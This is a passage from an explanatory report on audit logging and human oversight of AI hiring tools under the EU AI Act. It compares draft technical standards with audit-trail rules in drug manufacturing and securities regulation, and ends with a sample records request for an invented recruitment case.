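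The EDPS advises analysing all overrides. This is sensible because overrides are so rare that a random sample could miss them entirely. If recruiters override ten recommendations in 1,000, a random 10% sample has about a 35% chance of containing none of those overrides.

The checklist sets almost no thresholds, which makes it adaptable but easy to satisfy without real oversight. A company could meet the workload item by setting a limit of 2,000 applications per shift. It could also present a high override rate as proof of vigilance, although the EDPS warns that a system that often needs human correction is badly designed and should not be in use. An authority that adopted the checklist would have to ask for the underlying records and judge whether the company's limits made sense.

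The Dutch data protection authority has addressed the same problem under Article 22 of the GDPR. In March 2025, more than a year before it fined Uber, it opened a consultation on a draft tool for meaningful human intervention. The draft grouped its questions under people, technology and design, process, and governance, which cover much of what Uber failed to show in Amsterdam.

### The technical standards

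Two technical standards will probably influence what vendors log more than any checklist will. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and EN 18229-1 is a European standard on the same subject, written to support the AI Act. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one connects it to the law. A third document, EN 18229-3, covers human oversight.

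| Standard | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management at AI vendors | Published, and cited in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | AI system logging | Final draft by June 2026 |
| EN 18229-1 | Logging under the AI Act | Public enquiry from 28 May 2026 |
| EN 18229-3 | Human oversight under the AI Act | Public enquiry until 7 October 2026 |

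In a public enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments on a draft, which may still change considerably before the final vote.

The draft of EN 18229-1, excerpted in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which is broader than protection against tampering. A log with an intact hash chain would still lack integrity in this sense if it omitted a second score or attributed a colleague's click to recruiter 07. A vendor that read the draft's clause on log protection only as a demand for hashes would overlook most of this definition.

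The definition of an event is also helpful because it includes an expected change that does not occur. If the vendor's instructions require a recruiter to decide on every recommended rejection, and a letter goes out without that decision, the missing decision is an event. The software could check for a confirmation at 18:00 and log "review missing" if there was none. An ordinary log would have no entry, so a reader would have to notice the absence.

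The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must let an authority or the vendor verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This only indirectly supports the view that a tool sold as an aid to human decisions should log what the human decided. The draft's examples of events concern sensor readings, performance, security and data quality, not human decisions.

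The vendor has to select events based on the hazardous situations it has identified and how much traceability the system needs. If the harm would be irreversible, the draft requires the retention period to last until someone can identify and attribute the harm. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm. A discriminatory rejection for a job that has since gone to someone else might well be irreversible, in which case six months would be too short for many applicants. The vendor would have to estimate how long it takes people to discover discrimination.

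The draft has a separate clause on the people involved in a review, but only for remote biometric identification. The clause follows Article 12 and does not support the claim that every high-risk system must log reviewers' names.

ISO/IEC 24970 covers human decisions more fully. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the 2025 draft sorts the triggers for a log entry into operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association that sells consulting on the subject, describes the last group as interventions by users or operators. An override clearly fits that description, but a plain confirmation may not. If it doesn't, a vendor could follow the standard and still produce a log that omits confirmations such as R-2208.

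VDE also reports that the draft calls for user identifiers where privacy permits and prescribes no fixed format. Two vendors could therefore both follow the draft and produce logs that an authority could not easily combine. For storage, VDE mentions secure backups and rules on who may read, write or delete entries, but no hash or copy held outside the company.

The draft standard on human oversight is the most relevant to recruiter 07. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives its contents list, which has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and others for retrospective review, reaction times, overload and testing for automation bias. Article 14 requires vendors only to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, so a requirement to test for it would be a real improvement. However, the standard is likely to lead vendors to test their screens on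 a group of users before launch, which would not replace testing how the logistics company's recruiters perform in their normal work.

### What a vendor gains by following a standard

Once the European Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers (the presumption of conformity). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act.

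If the Commission cites EN 18229-1 and the vendor follows it, the ranking tool's logging would be presumed to comply. An authority could rebut that presumption, but it would have to show why the logging is inadequate instead of leaving the vendor to justify every design choice. Following the standard is voluntary, so a vendor may use another method if it can demonstrate that its system complies.

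The presumption helps the logistics company much less because it concerns the product. Even if a tool follows all the standards, the recruiter using it may be untrained and have 12 seconds per application.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies responsible, adopted special measures to have the AI Act standards ready by the last quarter of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). iTeh Standards now lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for EN 18229-1, which would leave only six months before the high-risk duties begin for recruitment tools.

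The only precedent for the time between adoption and citation is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as the first published standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October. If the logging standard kept to its schedule and took the same 94 days, the Commission would cite it around 1 September 2027. Vendors would then have three months to adapt, which is very little time to redesign a log, so they will probably have to build from the drafts and correct the differences later.

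### Guidance from the Commission

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only classification. Under them, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. The guidelines on the high-risk requirements, still forthcoming at that time, matter more for audit logs because they could settle how much Article 12 requires and what an employer must do under Article 26. The original Act called for guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and on Article 25, which covers responsibilities along the supply chain. The 2026 amendments added Article 26 to that list, so the Commission must now also explain the deployer's duties, including log retention and the choice of competent overseers.

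The amended Act sets no date for those guidelines, but it sets a date of 2 September 2027 for guidance, including a template, on how vendors should monitor systems after sale. If the template includes override rates, vendors will have a strong reason to collect them from their customers. Member states must also take the Commission's guidelines into account in their rules on penalties, so the guidelines have practical force even though they are not binding.

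### Audit trails in medicine factories

Medicines inspectors have worked with electronic audit trails for decades. In the EU, Annex 11 to the rules on good manufacturing practice covers computer systems. Under the 2011 version, manufacturers should consider, based on risk, having the system generate a record of all relevant changes and deletions. They must document the reason for each change and have the audit trail reviewed regularly.

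The American rule, 21 CFR Part 11, has been in force since 1997 and is more specific. It requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails for actions that create, modify or delete electronic records. A change must not hide the earlier entry, and the manufacturer has to keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval. R-2208 in its original form would fail the signature requirement, since it has an account number in place of a name and the word "confirmed" doesn't show what the recruiter checked.

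The Able Laboratories case shows how inspectors use these records. In 2005 the US Food and Drug Administration inspected this New Jersey maker of generic drugs and found that staff had manipulated test results to make failing products appear to pass. The laboratory software kept audit trails, but the company's quality unit had not reviewed them before releasing the products. Able recalled its entire product line and went bankrupt.

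Like these inspectors, an AI authority could ask who reads the audit trail as well as whether it exists, and compare the final report with the raw data behind it. At the logistics company, that would mean checking whether a manager had noticed 190 confirmations without an override and acted on it.

The comparison with laboratory audit trails does not extend to human judgement. A laboratory audit trail works well for catching a chemist who changes a result, but a recruiter who accepts every recommendation changes nothing, so her audit trail looks clean. Inspectors can also have a stored drug sample retested, whereas no second test can establish how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

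### Stockbrokers and write-once storage

American stockbrokers face a stricter storage rule. From 1997, Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required firms that kept certain records electronically to store them in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. In December 2016 FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for failing to do so. FINRA did not have to prove that anyone had altered a record, because the unprotected storage was itself the violation.

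In 2022 the SEC added an alternative that lets a firm use ordinary, editable storage if it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion. The trail must identify the person responsible, where applicable, and allow the firm to re-create the original record.

That approach would suit R-2207. If someone corrected the display time, the original would remain recoverable, and a reader could see who made the change. This would work only if the person making the edit could not alter the audit trail.

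An AI authority could not copy FINRA's case, however, because Article 12 doesn't require write-once storage or an audit trail of changes to the log. The authority would have to argue that an editable log failed to provide appropriate traceability, or that the company's altered file was misleading. The SEC also benefits from a system that can always re-create a deleted record, but under European data protection law such a system would defeat the purpose of erasing an applicant's data.

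The SEC's rule is also about preserving records. It can ensure that a broker's instruction is kept for years, but it was never meant to show that the broker thought carefully before giving it.

### A request for the recruitment file

A reasonable request in the invented case would include both the records the law requires and others that show how oversight worked. In the table, "law" means the Act requires the record or information, "recommended" means the EDPS advises keeping it, and "inferred" means the need for it follows from the questions an investigator has to answer.

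| Record | Who would supply it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically generated logs still within the retention period | Vendor and company, for the logs each controls | Law |
| Technical documentation, including the assessment of oversight measures | Vendor | Law |
| Instructions for use, including how to interpret the logs | Vendor | Law |
| Notice to applicants that the company uses the tool | Company | Law, though the Act prescribes no form |
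| Proof of recruiter 07's competence, training and authority in March 2028 | Company | Inferred from the duty in Article 26(2) |
| Results of the company's monitoring, and any warnings to the vendor | Company | Warnings: law. Other records: inferred |
| All overrides, with the company's analysis | Company | Recommended |
| Audited samples and disagreement rates between recruiters | Company | Recommended |
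| Results of seeded checks | Company | Recommended |
| Workload limits and actual caseloads | Company | Recommended |
| Performance targets for recruiters | Company | Inferred |
| Approval record and saved screen for APP-7315 | Company | Inferred |
| Hashes or seals held outside the company | Works council or auditor | Inferred |
| List of partitions, and of accounts that could write to them | Vendor and company | Inferred |

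The authority should treat these categories differently. A vendor that cannot produce its technical documentation is in breach for that reason alone. A company without seeded checks has broken no rule, but it must show in some other way that its recruiters can catch mistakes. A missing approval record is harder to judge, because the company may have had no duty to create or keep it.

The authority should also ask for the logs first, since they disappear soonest. By 20 October 2028 the entries for APP-7315 may be gone. But the company must still have any of the ranking tool's logs under its control that date from 20 April or later, and it probably has its own records of more recent reviews. The authority could examine how recruiter 07 handled those cases, including how long she kept each one open and whether she ever disagreed with the tool. It could also give her new applications and watch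 her work. None of this would establish what she did with APP-7315, but it could show whether the company's current oversight works, and the company can still correct it if it doesn't.
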